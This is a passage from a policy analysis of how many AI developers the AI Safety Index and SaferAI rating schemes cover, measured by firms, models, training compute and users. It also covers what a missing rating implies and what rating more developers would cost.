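|---|---|---|
| Rated by both | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | The same five |
| AI Safety Index only | Mistral, Z.ai | Mistral, Z.ai |
| SaferAI only | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Neither | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection AI |

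### Companies that signed at Seoul

Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty kept the promise, and SaferAI scored those twelve. Stelling and colleagues list six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other two, IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing rules for AI without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

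The list has hardly changed since. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework, and the other four do not appear to have published one either. But Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so the AI Office may have a framework from the company that the public cannot read.

SaferAI named eight companies as having no framework to score. Four of them still have a grade from the AI Safety Index. It gives Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-, and it also grades Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The other four, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, have no rating from either source.

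The 70 per cent figure in the first table depends heavily on SaferAI, whose study scores frameworks as they stood before February 2026. If those scores no longer counted, only seven of the 20 signatories (35 per cent) would have a rating. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so SaferAI may have revised some scores or added companies since the study.

### Developers of very large models

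Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They come from 12 developers, four of which are unrated: the Saudi oil company Aramco, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Huawei and the start-up Inflection AI.

A small change in the threshold would alter the result. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection AI barely exceed it, with estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ for their largest models. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ would leave eight developers, of which only ByteDance is unrated. Epoch AI had to infer many of the totals from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so some companies could be misclassified at either threshold. It also found 22 models that it thinks are below 10²⁵, though it could not rule out that they are above it.

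The bigger problem is that the list stops in mid-2025. Developers were already announcing about two such models a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Chinese companies in particular have advanced since. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable with the larger American models, and mentions recent releases from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. If all six companies have now passed 10²⁵, the group has at least 18 members, ten of them rated, and coverage is 56 per cent instead of 67. Moonshot is probably the most important company without a rating from either scheme.

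### Publishers of open-weight models

Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, announced its millionth model in September 2024. That figure counts models, not publishers, but even if publishers had uploaded an average of 1,000 models each, there would have been 1,000 publishers. The 16 rated companies would then be at most 1.6 per cent of publishers, and their true share is surely far lower.

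That percentage is not very alarming, because many of the uploads are small models or lightly altered copies of a large company's model. A hobbyist's translation tool, for example, does not need a safety rating. But someone who alters a copy can remove its safeguards and make it more dangerous than the original. The original developer's rating is then a poor guide to the copy's safety. A rater could instead assess the checks a hosting site makes before accepting an upload, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses a country's aviation regulator rather than each airline.

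Developers of medium-sized models fall between the second group and the third. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10²³ operations, the level at which the EU's lightest duties begin. The 12 developers of the larger models have 33 of them, an average of 2.75 each. At that rate, the 324 models would come from about 118 developers, and the 16 rated companies would be at most 14 per cent of them. Smaller developers probably have fewer models each, so the real number of developers is likely to be higher.

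### Coverage by firm and by use

A share of firms treats OpenAI and Aramco as equals. That can be misleading in either direction, as in trucking, where 94 per cent of companies are unrated but more than half of all companies own a single truck. For the 12 developers above 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's estimates allow two other measures:

| Share covered | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
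| Of 12 developers | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| Of their 33 models | 82% | 73% | 85% |
| Of the computation used to train them | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The last row is the closest available measure of capability. It covers the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure. xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 37 per cent of the total, but without it the two schemes together would still cover 91 per cent. The eight models with no figure all belong to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both schemes rate, so the true share is probably higher. By this measure, the raters have picked the right companies, at least as of mid-2025.

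Ratings would cover a smaller share of all AI computing power than of the computing power used for training. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI computing power does not belong to the leading developers. Some of it runs other companies' models, including open-weight models that users have altered.

Coverage by number of users is harder to calculate, because few developers publish comparable figures and many people use several products. But a minimum is easy to find. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. If the unrated developers together have U billion users, and each person counts once for every developer they use, then

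share of use covered ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + U)

because the other rated companies can only raise it. With 250 million users at unrated developers, at least 80 per cent of use would be covered, and with 500 million at least 67 per cent. OpenAI is one of 12 developers, or 8 per cent of the group, so a rater that graded it alone would cover a small share of firms and most likely a large share of users.

A worldwide figure can hide a gap in coverage in one country. Rating a company whose product a billion people use elsewhere doesn't help someone in China whose main chatbot comes from ByteDance.

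### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a well-known argument for suspecting that a company without a rating has something to hide.

Suppose every company knows how safe it is on a scale from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and a company can prove its level for free but cannot lie about it. If the public assumes that silent companies are average, it will treat them as 3s, so the 4s and 5s gain by disclosing their levels. The remaining silent companies are 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so the 3s disclose too. The average then falls to 1.5, and the 2s disclose. Only the 1s stay silent, and the public correctly concludes that any silent company is a 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, there would be no need to make disclosure mandatory.

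Ginger Zhe Jin, who co-wrote the first study of the Los Angeles restaurant grades, tested the argument in a laboratory with Michael Luca and Daniel Martin. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) describes their two-player game, which volunteers played for 45 rounds. The first player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the second player or send a blank, but could not show a false number. The second player then guessed the number, earning more the closer the guess was. The first player earned more the higher the guess was.

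Players showed high numbers and often hid low ones, although in theory the first player should show every number above 1. Hiding worked because guessers were not suspicious enough of a blank. If players hide every 1 and 2, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5. If guessers guess 2.5 when they see a blank, a player with a 2 gains half a point by hiding it. Players got closer to the theory when they learned the true number after each round. Customers of AI companies seldom get such feedback, because the harms that ratings mainly cover are rare.

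On the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey have an average overall score of 1.83, and the four that did not have an average of 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that did not, though Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Answering the survey counts in a company's favour, and the answers give reviewers more to reward. Google DeepMind, for example, has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy in the survey and got 5.6 out of 10 for its quality, slightly more than OpenAI, which publishes its policy in full. DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and Z.ai skipped that part. Both got 0, because the institute gives no points where it finds no information. This rule applies the unravelling argument by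 treating missing information as the worst case, and it gives companies a good reason to answer next time.

A company may have reasons for silence other than hiding bad results. If a large developer publishes a detailed safety framework, California can fine it for breaking the framework's promises. Publishing security details may help attackers. Treating silence as a sign of bad results also assumes that a company knows how safe its AI is. This is doubtful, since METR was not confident that even Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company that has never run safety tests has no results to hide, although its failure to run them is worrying in itself.

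### When nobody asked

This reasoning does not apply to a company that the rater chose not to assess. The Future of Life Institute starts from a leaderboard of model quality when it selects companies for its AI Safety Index, and it did not select Huawei, so Huawei could not have earned a grade by being careful.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Say that a reader thinks 40 per cent of developers have weak safety practices. If 80 per cent of weak developers ignore a survey but only 30 per cent of strong ones do, the chance that a silent developer is weak is

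(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64 per cent

If the rater leaves out half of all developers for reasons unrelated to safety, the same sum gives

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 40 per cent

which is where the reader started. The missing rating has told the reader nothing.

A company's absence from SaferAI's table carries some information, because SaferAI scored every signatory that published the kind of framework it promised at Seoul. An outsider can infer from MiniMax's absence that it has broken its promise, which is a fair mark against it. The same inference would be wrong for Aramco, which made no such promise. When raters choose companies by capability, being unrated can also count in a company's favour, because a developer whose models are too weak to make a leaderboard may pose less danger, however careless it is.

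A developer's failure to publish information is easier to interpret when the law requires publication. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with exceptions, so a missing summary is possible evidence of a breach. AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries in August 2026 and believes that another 20 are missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found one. MiniMax has no safety rating and looks like one of the most secretive companies on safety frameworks, but it was more open about training data than Alibaba or DeepSeek, which do have safety grades.

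### What it would cost to rate every large developer

No AI rater publishes its cost per company, but some publish staff numbers. These allow a rough estimate of the cost of rating the 12 developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

The cheapest method is to score published documents. SaferAI used four people to score 12 companies but does not report their hours. If all four worked full-time for six months, the job took two person-years. The EU's AI Office has about four safety staff for each company that received its safety questions. The most expensive method is to place a team of examiners inside each company, plausibly ten people. The estimates below assume that a staff member costs $150,000 a year with overheads, and an examiner $300,000.

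| Method | Staff for 12 developers | Cost a year | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring published documents | 2 | $0.3 million | $25,000 |
| Supervision like the AI Office's | 48 | $7.2 million | $600,000 |
| Examiners inside the company | 120 | $36 million | $3 million |

Rating only the four unrated developers would cost a third of these sums. A single donor could pay for the first method, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why ByteDance has no score. Lack of material is a better explanation, because document scorers have nothing to read when a company has no framework.

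The deeper methods cost more, but their cost is still modest compared with that of AI development. Epoch AI says that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of dollars, and the most advanced models hundreds of millions. Supervision like the AI Office's would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $30 million training run, and examiners would add 10 per cent. Examiners would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $300 million run. Charging every developer the same fee would therefore be hard on those just above the threshold.

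Supervision will cost more as the number of developers grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. At 2.75 models per developer, that is roughly 37 to 111 developers. Supervision like the AI Office's would then need about 150 to 450 people and cost $22 million to $67 million a year. The AI Office's trouble filling its posts suggests that hiring that many experts would be harder than finding the money.

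### The case for rating only the largest

A few companies have most of the capability and most of the users, which is the argument for concentrating ratings on them. Twelve careful ratings would probably prevent more harm than a hundred superficial ones. Large companies also have the staff to answer raters' questions, while a start-up with 20 employees might have to take an engineer off safety work to fill in the forms.

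The "largest" developers can be defined in several ways. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds based on a developer's number of employees, the cost of the computing behind a model, or the model's number of commercial users. A threshold based on employees would miss a small team with a powerful model, and one based on cost would miss a cheap model that is nearly as capable as an expensive one. Counting users would miss a model used only inside the company that developed it, and would be hard to do for open-weight models because nobody knows how many people run downloaded copies.

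A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies every year. Epoch AI forecasts that 61 to 528 models will exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, used in American state laws, by 2030. That range is too wide for a rater to plan its staffing. A rater could instead cover the developers of any model trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest one. Epoch AI's central forecast is 11 new models of that kind in 2030, though the range is 3 to 56. But a dangerous model would leave the group once much bigger ones appeared, even though it was still just as dangerous.

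### The case for a light check on everyone

The best argument for looking at smaller developers is that a rater can't know which of them matter until it has looked. Moonshot was outside both rating schemes before it produced a model that people compare with those of the leading American developers, and no rater had a record of its practices to start from. Without a rating, a careful small company also has no way to show that it is careful, which gives it less reason to spend money on safety.

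A light check could cover four factual questions: whether the developer has a published safety framework, whether outsiders tested its latest model before release, whether researchers can report a dangerous flaw to it, and whether it has published any account of a serious incident. At two days each, checking 200 developers would take 400 working days, or about two people working for a year. At $150,000 per person, that would cost $300,000, the same as scoring 12 companies' documents in depth.

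AI Accountability Lab has shown that a small research group can do something similar. It graded 38 of the training-data summaries it found, mostly giving them a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. But the summaries were hard to find. The researchers came across some only by accident, and it was often unclear which models a summary covered. Two days per developer may be too little if companies make their documents hard to find, so a light check would work better if developers had to submit the answers themselves.

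People might read too much into a pass, since a company could answer yes to all four questions with a vague framework, an incompetent tester and an inbox that nobody reads. New American trucking companies face a similar check, and their regulator avoids this problem by not calling the result a rating. An AI rater could likewise publish the four answers without a grade. It could then reserve full ratings for the largest developers and any smaller one whose models improve suddenly.

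Nobody can currently tell whether an unrated developer is hiding something or was never asked. If a rater used a light check to ask every developer the same four questions and published a list of those that did not reply, customers would know that a missing answer was the developer's choice and could reasonably hold it against the company.
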